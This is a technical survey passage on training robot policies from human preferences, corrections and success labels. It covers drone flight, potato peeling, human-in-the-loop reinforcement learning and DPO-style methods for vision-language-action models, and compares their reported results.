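The researchers then flew the policies on a real 220-gram drone, with no further training. All four flew continuous powerloops: one trained on the hand-written reward, one trained with Preference PPO, and two trained with REC, using scripted labels for one and human labels for the other. The flights are good evidence that the policies transfer to hardware, but they don't show that REC flies better than the older method. The drone also flew a vertical figure of eight that it learned from human comparisons alone, with no hand-written reward and the same training settings as the powerloop.

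Comparisons were practical here because training did not use the real drone. This requires a simulator accurate enough for the policy to work on the real drone afterwards, and Merk and colleagues used one with aerodynamic corrections fitted to flight data. The people comparing flights also need to see them clearly. The 2025 version describes watching pairs of animations as time-consuming, and notes that the same loop can look better or worse from another angle. Whoever places the camera therefore needs some idea beforehand of what the finished manoeuvre should look like.

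The hand-written reward penalised rapidly changing commands to protect the drone. Someone watching an animation can see a ragged loop but can't directly see thrust, rotation rates or energy use, so a policy trained on that person's answers may look good while working the motors harder than necessary.

### Peeling a potato

Simulators are less useful for peeling potatoes with a knife, because the flesh deforms and varies from one potato to the next. In *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026), Lin, Deng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore trained on a real arm. The robot had already learned to peel before they added human preferences to the training.

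An operator steered the arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves and turns in every direction, and recorded 50 single knife strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes. A potato yields about six strokes, so the potato data took about 33 potatoes. A *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, learned to imitate the strokes using images from two wrist cameras and readings from a force sensor. It sent ten commands a second to a separate controller, which adjusted the joints 500 times a second and let the arm give way when it met resistance.

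An expert then scored the recorded strokes instead of comparing them. The expert put the thickness of the peel in each half-second into one of six categories, and gave the whole stroke a score from 0 to 9 for qualities such as length and continuity. A lookup table converted both into numbers between 0 and 1, and a weighted sum of these gave the reward for each step. For apples, thickness made up 85% of the weight. A half-second of ideal thickness in a long but rather thick peel received a reward of $0.85 \times 1.0 + 0.15 \times 0.8 = 0.97$. If the thickness score was below 0.1, as it was for a gouge into the flesh, the whole-stroke score didn't count.

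The reward model learned to predict these numbers directly, so it didn't need the Bradley-Terry formula. On strokes held out from training, it ranked more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert.

Lin and colleagues then froze the imitation policy and trained a small second network to add a correction to each of its actions:

$$a^{\text{final}}_t = a^{\text{base}}_t + a^{\text{res}}_t$$

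If the frozen policy would tilt the blade by 10 degrees where the operator had tilted it by 12, the correction should be 2 degrees. The loss at each step is

$$w_t\, \big\lVert a^{\text{res}}_t - (a_t - a^{\text{base}}_t) \big\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \big\lVert a^{\text{res}}_t \big\rVert^2, \qquad w_t \propto e^{k r_t}$$

Here $a_t$ is the operator's action and $r_t$ is the reward. With $k = 2$, a step with reward 1 would count about seven times as much as a step with reward 0. The last term keeps the corrections small. This is weighted imitation rather than trial and error. The robot tries nothing new during refinement, so this stage doesn't risk the hardware or use any potatoes. However, the corrections can only draw on actions the operator took in the recordings.

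Each version of the policy then had five trials on apples and five on potatoes, where a success was a peel scoring above 3:

| Version | Apples: successes | Apples: score | Potatoes: successes | Potatoes: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3 of 5 | 3.8 | 4 of 5 | 5.9 |
| Correction trained on both kinds of score | 5 of 5 | 7.1 | 5 of 5 | 7.3 |
| Correction trained on thickness only | 2 of 5 | 3.8 | 3 of 5 | 4.0 |
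| Correction trained on whole-stroke scores only | 0 of 5 | 1.4 | 3 of 5 | 4.4 |
| Imitation policy retrained directly | 0 of 5 | 1.2 | 2 of 5 | 3.0 |

The largest gain in success, 40 percentage points on apples, amounts to two extra peels, and the gain on potatoes amounts to one. Differences this small can easily be due to chance, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily. The rise in the average apple score from 3.8 to 7.1 is more persuasive. The gap between 5 of 5 and 0 of 5 is also more persuasive, and it suggests that refinement can easily ruin a working policy. Apples tolerate little variation in peel thickness and have slippery, strongly curved surfaces, so a small mistake ends the stroke.

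The study doesn't test preference comparisons, but its results suggest that judging whole strokes wouldn't be enough. A correction trained only on whole-stroke scores did worse than no correction, and choosing the better of two strokes gives less information than scoring each from 0 to 9. The supply of potatoes wouldn't have limited the number of comparisons, since 200 recorded strokes form 19,900 possible pairs. The difficulty is that a stroke can be good for two seconds and then dig in, and the feedback needs to show when that happened. Comparing half-second clips might provide this information, but nobody has tried it on this task.

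Relying on one expert also limits the method to that person's standard. The researchers set the tables and weights separately for apples and potatoes, and someone who minds thick peel less would need different settings.

### A person at the controls

Someone who watches a robot train can also take over when it goes wrong. Luo, Xu and colleagues at Berkeley built their 2024 system HIL-SERL around this. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), training goes as follows:

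1. An operator moves the arm by SpaceMouse for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A network learns to tell them apart from camera images, and its verdict becomes the reward.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises. Whenever it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over, corrects it and hands back control.
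4. An off-policy algorithm trains on the robot's own experience and the human data in equal shares.

The algorithm uses the operator's actions as examples but can find better ones. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves, until the robot works alone.

HIL-SERL learned tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling shelves and flipping an object in a pan. It succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each individual task. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the real robot, and fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. Policies trained only to imitate people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, usually with the same amount of human data.

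The human data made this speed possible. Luo and colleagues tested the robot without demonstrations or corrections on three tasks, and it failed every time. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time at inserting the memory card and never at assembling a car dashboard. It learned to flip the object perfectly, so corrections aren't always necessary. An operator has to watch the robot for the whole session, which takes more human time than the 700 comparisons of 2017 did.

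*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats an operator's takeover as a preference against what the robot was about to do, information that HIL-SERL doesn't use. When an operator takes over, the system records the operator's action $a_p$ and the action $a_w$ that the policy had proposed. Both belong to the same state, so the comparison avoids the usual problem of two clips that start in different situations. The robot also never has to carry out the rejected action.

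The method doesn't fit a reward model to these pairs. It adds the following term to the ordinary loss for the policy's current action $a$:

$$g(s)\, \big( \lVert a - a_p \rVert - \lVert a - a_w \rVert \big)$$

Reducing this term moves the action towards what the operator did and away from what the operator overrode. The factor $g(s)$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly this applies in state $s$. In states where someone intervened, the system subtracts the critic's value for the action the policy would choose now from its value for the operator's action, and trains $g(s)$ towards the logistic function of the difference. If the operator's action is worth 0.5 more than the policy's, the target is 0.62. If the policy has since found an action worth 0.5 more than the operator's, the target drops to 0.38. In all other states, training pushes $g(s)$ towards zero, because nobody has expressed a preference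 there.

Mo and colleagues tested OHP-RL on a real Franka arm. The arm had to press a bell from above without tipping it over, push a ball to a target, and pick up and move a sandbag. They compared it with HIL-SERL, with HG-DAgger, which only imitates the corrections, and with SiLRI, from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), which imitates them more or less closely depending on the state. The table shows success rates without human help after training:

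| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing the ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving the sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

OHP-RL clearly outperforms the other methods only on the ball task. It also needed less help during training, as its intervention rates fell faster than the other methods', but Mo and colleagues plot this effort as curves and don't report total hours or interventions. On the bell task, the policy learned to approach from above, while a policy trained without the preferences tended to approach sideways, close to the surface.

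With preferences alone and no reward for completing the task, success on the bell fell from 100% to 34%. But the preferences made the method less dependent on skilled corrections. When operators only pulled the arm back to a safe area instead of guiding it towards the sandbag's destination, SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%.

HIL-SERL did poorly here despite its perfect scores in the original study. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports even worse results, with HIL-SERL succeeding in 0% to 17% of attempts on five tasks. The tasks, robots, training times and operators all differed between studies. The SiLRI study reports that the timing of interventions strongly affects how well HIL-SERL learns. It suggests that operators complete the first three to five attempts themselves, then let the robot explore even after a serious mistake, and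 demonstrate the whole task again if it fails five times in a row, but acknowledges that people can't follow this routine strictly. Rankings of these methods therefore partly reflect differences between operators.

ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training on tasks that included unscrewing a cap and routing two cables. At ten commands a second, that is about 11,000 to 38,000 steps, whereas learning from scratch takes millions. ReF-HIL's final success rates ranged from 91.7% to 100%, though each method was tested with only one trained policy per task.

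### Interventions that come late

When an operator rescues a failing attempt, the algorithm can overvalue the mistakes that came before the rescue. Suppose the arm drifts off course, the operator takes over, and the cup reaches the table ten steps later. The attempt counts as a success worth 1. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the drift is then valued at about 0.9, even though it caused the takeover. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) addresses this by looking for the poor stretch before the takeover and lowering its value, by an amount that depends on how the operator's action compares with the policy's own. On five real-robot tasks, this raised the average success rate by 24.5% and made training 1.3 times as fast.

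That stretch is harder to find when people wait before they act. ReF-HIL lowers the value of up to ten actions, or one second, before each takeover. But *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), in which people supervised a robot exploring an area, describes a much longer delay. One operator deliberately waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. At ten actions a second, such a wait would cover 100 to 200 actions. Experienced operators gave the robot more time than novices did, so it may be harder to tell from their interventions where the trouble began.

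*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that leaves its path and heads for a tree. If the expert takes over just before the vehicle would hit the tree, the policy learns to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not to stay on the path.

Their remedy turns the interventions into comparisons. After taking over, the expert rates how late the intervention came, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had already happened or that nobody could prevent. The program treats this rating as the amount of error the expert was willing to tolerate. Suppose an expert stepped in at level 3 during one stretch of driving and let another continue at level 1. The errors in the first stretch exceeded a high limit, while those in the second stayed below a low one, so the first must have been worse. If the levels were reversed, either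 stretch could be the worse one, so the program would make no comparison. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs gives each action a cost, and the policy learns to imitate the expert while keeping the cost low.

People supervised a simulated car in three traffic settings. One of the methods in the comparison asked them to choose between pairs of clips in the usual way, with at least as many queries as there were interventions, and also trained on the same expert driving:

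| Share of drives ending in a crash or leaving the correct lane | Delayed interventions | Pairwise choices | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 83% | 85% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 32% | 36% |
| Intersection | 40% | 46% | 45% |

On the highway, the policy learned far more from interventions than from the 2,200 pairwise choices. Part of the advantage came from extra unsupervised drives, which the method could use because no one has to label a crash. Without those drives, the failure rate was 50%, still well below that of the other methods. Replacing the expert's ratings of the delay with rough guesses gave a failure rate of 58%.

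Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect of delay by itself, using a simulated humanoid, with a program acting as the expert. With equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 when interventions came early and 3,343 when they came late. Nobody tested the method on a physical robot, where people would have to rate their delays either while supervising the robot or afterwards from a recording.

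Even a timely intervention isn't always a reliable preference. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robot tasks and tended to step in when progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. If the errors were random, each pair of actions would carry between 0.001 and 0.12 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an ideal query. A takeover partly makes up for this by producing many such pairs in a few seconds. These errors are a good reason for OHP-RL to give the operator's action less weight once the critic rates the policy's own action more highly. Unlike someone with time to compare two finished clips, an operator who takes over has to act before seeing where either action leads.

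### What comparisons leave unsaid about safety

A comparison records which of two movements a person prefers, but not whether either is acceptable. If the arm hits the table hard in one clip and harder in the other, the person picks the gentler hit and the reward model learns to score that movement higher. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so they can't set a reward level below which the robot should stop.

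Rare accidents may not appear in the comparisons at all. If an arm drops the cup in one clip out of 10,000, then 700 randomly chosen pairs of clips have only a 13% chance of including a drop. Even a reward model that penalises drops may not prevent them, because reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. Suppose the reward is 10 for a fast delivery, 9 for a slow one and −50 for a broken cup. If moving fast breaks the cup once in 100 attempts, it still averages 9.4, so the policy moves fast. The cup's owner might well prefer slow deliveries, and the case for them is much stronger if the accident injures someone.

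Studies on physical robots therefore rely on other parts of the system for much of the protection. In HIL-SERL, a low-level controller limits the commands that reach the arm during contact, so the policy can try random actions without breaking the parts. In the peeling study, the controller lets the knife give way. In OHP-RL, the operator both provides the preferences and prevents accidents.

Luo, Wang and colleagues also let the operator mark a state as unrecoverable. Training then gives that state the value of failing for the rest of the attempt, which lowers the value of the actions that led there. Choosing between two clips can't show that a state is unrecoverable, because the better clip may still end with the plug out of reach.

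Language-model developers can use a filter to check a complete answer before anyone sees it. A robot's controller can also block a command, but it has only a fraction of a second to do so and must predict the command's physical effects.

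## Adjusting pretrained robot models directly from preferences

The potato-peeling arm began with a policy learned by imitation, and large pretrained models now provide a similar starting point for many tasks. Robotics researchers have therefore begun to adopt methods from language modeling that adjust a model directly from preferences, without first fitting a reward model.

### A reference policy for robots

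VLAs commonly generate actions in one of two ways. OpenVLA, an openly available model with seven billion parameters, generates them one token at a time, much as a language model generates text. π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, use *flow matching*, which gradually turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. Smaller diffusion policies work in a similar way. Any of these models can serve as the reference policy for a KL penalty.

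Pretraining gives robot models less of a head start than it gives language models. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that π0.5 never put a cube on a plate with their robot arm until they had trained it on 100 demonstrations. A robot's reference policy is therefore usually a pretrained model trained further on demonstrations of one task, whereas a language model can make a reasonable attempt at almost any prompt.

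### Removing the reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

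The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, and nobody has to calculate it. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained gives the loss for one comparison:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

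Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 20% each, and training moves the preferred one to 30% and the other to 10%. With $\beta = 1$, the policy now predicts the person's choice with probability $1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5)$, or 75%. Training needs only the comparisons and two copies of the model, one of them frozen.

### Four obstacles

For a robot, the same rearrangement works on one action at a time. Let $V(s)$ be the future reward, minus penalties, that the best policy can expect from state $s$. Adding up the steps of a complete attempt gives

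$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \text{total reward} - V(s_0) - \text{luck}$$

The luck term adds up, over all steps, how much the value of the robot's next state exceeded the average value expected after its action. In text generation, the action fully determines the next state, so the luck term is zero. Two answers to the same prompt also have the same $V(s_0)$, so the left-hand side ranks them exactly by reward.

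When two robot attempts start in different states, as they often do, the $V(s_0)$ terms do not cancel. If the cup starts beside its target in one attempt and across the room in the other, DPO wrongly attributes the benefit of the easier start to the robot's actions in the first attempt.

Luck causes a similar error. Suppose a robot with a correct grip still drops the cup one time in ten, and a delivered cup is worth 10 points. Two attempts with almost the same grip may differ by 10 points by chance. DPO attributes this gap to small differences in movement and makes the lucky attempt's movements more likely. Such errors partly average out over many comparisons, but a robot gets few.

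Action tokens add another problem, because DPO doesn't measure how far a policy's movement is from the operator's. OpenVLA divides each movement's range into small intervals and gives each interval a token. If an operator turned the gripper by 12 degrees, a policy that favours 13 degrees is nearly right and one that favours 40 is badly wrong. But both policies may give the token for 12 degrees the same low probability, and DPO uses only that probability.

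Calculating an action's probability under a diffusion or flow-matching policy takes a lot of computation, so researchers use the error from the model's ordinary training instead. In flow matching, training mixes a recorded action with random noise, and the network predicts the direction from the noise to the action. If $\ell$ is the average squared error of this prediction, then $\ell_{\text{ref}} - \ell_\theta$ measures how much better the trained policy fits the action than the reference policy does. This difference is an approximate substitute for the log-ratio in DPO.

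### Comparing clips from different starts

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the first two problems by changing the assumption about what people judge. If people choose the clip with less regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, their choice depends on how good each action was compared with the best one available in that state. The policy's log-probabilities measure exactly this, so the starting value and luck never enter the calculation. Leaving out discounting, the loss for a preferred clip A and a rejected clip B is

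$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \sum_{t \in A} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha \sum_{t \in B} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)$$

$\alpha$ sets how much randomness the best policy keeps. With $\alpha = 1$, if the policy gives the actions in clip A a combined probability of 10% and those in clip B 1%, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is 10/11, or about 91%. DPO is the special case in which clips last one step and start in the same state. The new loss also fixes the zero point, which comparisons of rewards leave undetermined, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1.

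Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six of MetaWorld's simulated arm tasks. With 10,000 comparisons and exact object positions as input, it did better on five tasks than a method that fits a reward first. With camera images, the two performed about equally on most tasks, but the new method trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 because it needed only one network. A program labeled the comparisons by estimating regret, so the method's assumption about how people judge was true by design.

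The results on human answers were mixed. On four sets of recordings from the *Preference Transformer* study, the new method scored 85 on average and the Preference Transformer 88. The new method was far better on one set and far worse on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who judged the set where it did far worse followed rules planned in advance, which regret may describe poorly. Because each set had only 100 or 500 answers, they also had to train a second model to predict people's choices between whole clips and use it to label many more pairs, which made the method somewhat less simple.

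The approach is still used, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on its loss. However, the approach still needs the probability of each action, so it does not solve the problem with diffusion and flow-matching policies.

### Arranging a common start

Another option is to keep DPO and start both attempts in the same state. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) did this with OpenVLA, comparing whole attempts and summing the log-ratios of all the actions in each. On a real arm, it succeeded in 50.3% of trials across 30 tasks, compared with 39.3% for a version of DPO that compared single steps and 32.3% for imitation alone.

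Software rather than people made these comparisons, because Zhang and colleagues considered human labelling too slow and expensive. A vision-language model split each task into stages, a language model wrote a cost function for each stage, and a program combined the costs with a success label and the policy's own probability for the attempt. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, also avoid new robot attempts. They draw the coming movement onto a recorded camera image, treat the recorded action as preferred, and use an action from another image as the rejected one. These pairs train the model to rely more on the image, but they contain no information about how anyone wants the robot to move.

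*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses human corrections to collect pairs of movements that start from the same situation. When a robot makes a mistake, the operator has it move back to its position just before the mistake. A headset shows the earlier camera image so that the operator can put the objects back in place. The operator then demonstrates the right movement, which forms a pair with the robot's failed one.

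The failed path and the demonstrated path separate after the first moment, so states on the failed path have no good action recorded for them. A program supplies one by drawing a smooth curve from the robot's position back to the demonstrated path. Many of the preferred actions are therefore movements that nobody performed, and they could lead the robot into an obstacle between the two paths.

Wu and colleagues use the prediction error in place of probability, since their models use flow matching. But DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two scores. A policy with scores of 3 for the good action and −2 for the bad one has the same loss as a policy with −100 and −105. The second policy has moved far away from both actions and may do something useless. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty for each score $r$:

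$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(r) + \log \sigma(-r)\big]$$

The penalty is smallest at $r = 0$, where the policy fits the action exactly as well as the reference policy does. For the two policies above, it comes to about 2.7 and 102.5. The full method also includes ordinary imitation of the good actions. The researchers tested each part on a task in which two arms packed cosmetics, after one round of training:

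| Training loss | Success, familiar positions | Success, new positions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, penalty and imitation | 94% | 91% |
| DPO and penalty | 88% | 81% |
| Imitation only | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
| DPO only | 13% | 5% |

During training with DPO alone, the score of the good actions fell to around −100, although the gap between good and bad actions stayed positive. The failed attempts were useful once the penalty kept the scores under control, especially when objects started in new positions. Imitation alone can't use failed attempts this way because it never learns which actions to avoid.

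### Learning without pairs

Resetting a scene is slow, and sometimes impossible once something has broken or spilled. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Renmin University developed HAPO, a method that doesn't need preference pairs. A person watches the robot and takes over with a SpaceMouse when it runs into trouble. The program marks the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and all other actions, including the person's corrections, as desirable.

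HAPO builds on KTO, a language-model method that learns from answers marked good or bad one at a time. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, inspired it. The score of an action is $r = \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, and training maximises

$$\lambda_D\, \sigma(r - z_0) \ \text{for a desirable action}, \qquad \lambda_U\, \sigma(z_0 - r) \ \text{for an undesirable one}$$

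The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained and reference policies. Each action has its own term, so training does not require a good and a bad action from the same state.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ deal with the problem of scale. The program converts the policy's tokens back into a movement and measures its distance from the recorded one. It divides this distance by the sum of the distances in the training batch to get $w$, then sets

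$$\lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w}$$

With both constants set to 5 for illustration, a desirable action gets a weight of 0.22 if $w$ is 0.05 and 0.78 if $w$ is 0.3. For an undesirable action, the two weights are swapped. Training therefore concentrates on good actions that the policy still gets badly wrong and on bad actions that it still nearly reproduces.

Xia and colleagues first trained OpenVLA on 300 demonstrations across four simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and making coffee, then collected 50 attempts with human corrections for each task. They also tested adaptation on three tasks in which they changed the position of a peg, the background or the look of the blocks, using 20 corrected attempts and 20 of the old demonstrations. The last column shows how well the adapted models still did the original versions of those three tasks:

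| Method | Four tasks | Three changed tasks | Original versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 40.5% | 21.3% | 39.3% |
| Imitation including corrections | 39.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| DPO | 37.0% | 14.0% | 33.3% |
| GRAPE's loss | 41.5% | 19.3% | 35.3% |
| KTO | 43.5% | 24.0% | 39.3% |
| HAPO | 48.0% | 28.0% | 45.3% |

DPO was at a disadvantage because it didn't use the robot's real failures. It needs pairs of good and bad actions, and the researchers made the bad ones by adding random noise to the model's own actions. The comparison with KTO is more informative and suggests that the weights account for a little over half of HAPO's improvement on the four tasks.

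A real robot arm had to fit a square piece onto a stick. After training on 100 demonstrations, it succeeded in 65% of 20 trials. HAPO raised this to 85% using 20 corrected attempts, though that is only four more successes. HAPO also improved results when the researchers moved the stick (from 25% to 55%), changed the tablecloth (from 10% to 30%) or used a stick of another colour (from 25% to 55%). Across all four conditions, successes rose from 25 to 45 out of 80, which is unlikely to be chance. Training with GRAPE's loss instead gave 36 successes, so HAPO's lead over that method is less certain.

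The real demonstrations ran at 20 actions a second, so ten actions last half a second. Some operators wait much longer before they step in, and HAPO would then mark most of the mistake as desirable. The researchers tested only models that output action tokens and left diffusion policies for future work.

In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) taught a pair of real robot arms to fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts in a particular way. Each policy learned from 60 demonstrations of the fold the user wanted and 60 of one they didn't. A score of 1 meant every step of the fold was right. Averaged over nine garment-and-fold combinations, DPO scored 0.55, no better than the 0.56 for imitating only the good demonstrations. KTO scored 0.66, and the researchers' own method, which adds extra weight to good and bad examples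 that look alike, scored 0.69. Each policy had only ten runs per combination and results varied widely, but marking examples one at a time again worked better than DPO's pairs.

### Steering towards behaviour the robot has never shown

These methods all rely on somebody demonstrating or correcting a movement, or on a program ranking attempts. Rho and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology wanted users to change a robot's style just by choosing among its own attempts, even if none of the early attempts showed the style they wanted. Their method, PrefPI, repeats four steps:

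1. The robot makes a batch of attempts.
2. The user picks the best of them, for example the top 40%.
3. The program trains the model on the chosen attempts with a marker added to the instruction, and on all successful attempts so far without the marker.
4. The robot makes the next batch by running the model both with and without the marker and exaggerating the difference.

The last step uses *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation. If $v_1$ is the network's output with the marker and $v_0$ its output without, the robot uses

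$$v = v_0 + w\,(v_1 - v_0)$$

The researchers set $w$ to 5 for their VLA experiments in simulation and kept that value for the real arm. In a simplified example, the model would lift a cube by 10 cm without the marker and by 11 cm with it. Imitating the chosen attempts corresponds to $w = 1$ and would give a lift of only 11 cm. Guidance with $w = 5$ gives $10 + 5 \times 1 = 15$ cm, which is higher than in the attempts the user chose. The next batch contains higher lifts to choose from, and the process repeats.

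Rho and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the method, stronger guidance never lowers the average quality of the attempts as the user sees it. The proof assumes that the model without the marker reproduces the robot's current behaviour, but in practice that model also trains on older successes to keep the behaviour varied. The proof also does not cover whether the robot still completes the task.

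PrefPI was tested on a real robot arm that had learned to move a cube by training on 100 demonstrations. With 150 labelled attempts, in three batches of 50, it raised the cube's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, which was enough to clear an obstacle. Three more batches added only 0.6 cm. With another 150 attempts, the robot learned to finish the task in 10.8 seconds instead of 19.8, and in a separate experiment it learned to throw the cube 4.5 times as far. The success rate stayed above 90% in most batches.

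Strong steering was less reliable in simulation. π0.5 carried a bowl 65% higher after 320 attempts and pushed a plate about twice as far in the preferred direction after 200. In most of these experiments, the success rate stayed above 90% for about the first half of the change in behaviour, but the strongest steering lowered it by 20% to 30%. A smaller diffusion policy's success rate fell to roughly 30% in a task where the arm had to take a wider path towards an object.

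Rho and colleagues blame a lack of variety in that policy's starting behaviour, where detours averaged 1.90 cm and hardly varied. To test this, they trained two versions of π0.5 on 100 artificial demonstrations each. The carrying height averaged 15 cm in both sets, but ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one and from 14 to 16 cm in the other. After steering, the version trained on the more varied set carried the bowl at about 24 cm and succeeded more than 85% of the time, while the other reached about 20 cm and succeeded about half the time. Demonstrators who vary how they do a task may therefore make a robot easier to adjust later.

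The researchers also compared PrefPI with other methods on simulated tasks, giving every method the same number of labelled attempts. One was FDPP, which first fits a reward model to people's preferences and then trains a diffusion policy on it by reinforcement learning:

| Task | PrefPI | DPO | FDPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a can further to one side | Largest change | Smaller change | Smaller change |
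| Moving a can faster | Largest change | Smaller change | No meaningful change |
| Taking a wider path to an object | Large change, about 30% success | Smaller change | Larger change and higher success than PrefPI |

FDPP also made 50 unlabelled attempts per round for its reinforcement learning, so it used about twice as much robot time. Its win on the last task shows that a separate reward model can be worth fitting, although 50 labelled attempts per round may often be too few to fit a good one. DPO needed changes to work, because training could reduce its loss just by making the policy worse at reproducing the rejected attempts. Rho and colleagues limited how much this could reduce the loss, much as Wu and colleagues did with their penalty.

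In simulation, a program ranked the attempts by measured speed or distance. Height and throwing distance are also easy to measure on a real arm. These experiments are good evidence of how much rankings can change a policy, although they don't test preferences for qualities that people can see but not measure, such as whether a movement looks careful.

Finally, Rho and colleagues tested policies that succeeded about half the time, marking successful attempts as preferred over failed ones. PrefPI did well, but imitating the preferred attempts worked slightly better on two of the three tasks. If users only want the robot to succeed more often, they may not need comparisons.

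### The case for success labels

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, 2025) compares robot training to learning to assemble boxes, where a teacher shows the basics and corrects mistakes, but the learner also has to practise alone. Its method trains a large VLA using demonstrations, optional corrections and a success label for each attempt, without preference comparisons.

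The reward is −1 for every step until the task is done, with a large extra penalty for failure. From this, a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 100 steps at one moment and 80 steps ten steps later. The robot has saved 10 steps more than the time it used, so its actions had an *advantage* of

$$-10 + (-80) - (-100) = +10$$

If the second prediction were 95, the advantage would be −5. In this way, a single label at the end of an attempt provides feedback on its individual parts. Faster work also scores higher, even though no one explicitly asks for speed.

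The program adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if the advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model learns to imitate all the labeled data, good and bad. When the model is used, its input always includes "Advantage: positive". *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* uses the same idea with scores from human comparisons. Because the method is ordinary imitation with an extra input, it works with flow matching and doesn't require computing an action's probability.

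Amin and colleagues count every human correction as positive, but they don't expect corrections alone to be enough. A person who takes over interrupts the robot's work, the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and people can't easily correct something as subtle as overall speed. They intend the robot to learn the rest from its own attempts.

Training on the robot's own experience more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. No study of human comparisons has reported similar results on tasks this long. However, the model had first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations,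 and the researchers did not test training on human comparisons on the same tasks.

Wu and colleagues directly compared FlowPRO's loss with the "positive" and "negative" labels from $\pi^*_{0.6}$. They used each method to train π0 and π0.5 on four two-armed tasks, including inserting a USB plug and packing a pencil case, with the same human corrections. FlowPRO succeeded 92% to 99% of the time and led by 2 to 7 percentage points in every case. This is good evidence that pushing a policy away from bad actions can help more than labelling them. But the researchers were testing their own method against their own version of a rival, without the rival's pretraining. FlowPRO's pairs also come from an operator's corrections, so the result doesn't show that choosing between two videos would help.

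GRAPE's experiments suggest that both the success label and the other ranking criteria matter. Simulated success averaged 43.1% when Zhang and colleagues ranked attempts by all their criteria, but 34.6% when they paired successes with failures at random. Leaving out the success label lowered the average about as much, to 34.4%. On the real robot, the version trained for task completion collided with something in 39% of trials, compared with 30% for the version trained for safety. A success label can capture some of the other criteria if success is defined strictly enough. In one of Amin and colleagues' laundry tasks, a folded shirt counted as a success only if its collar faced up.

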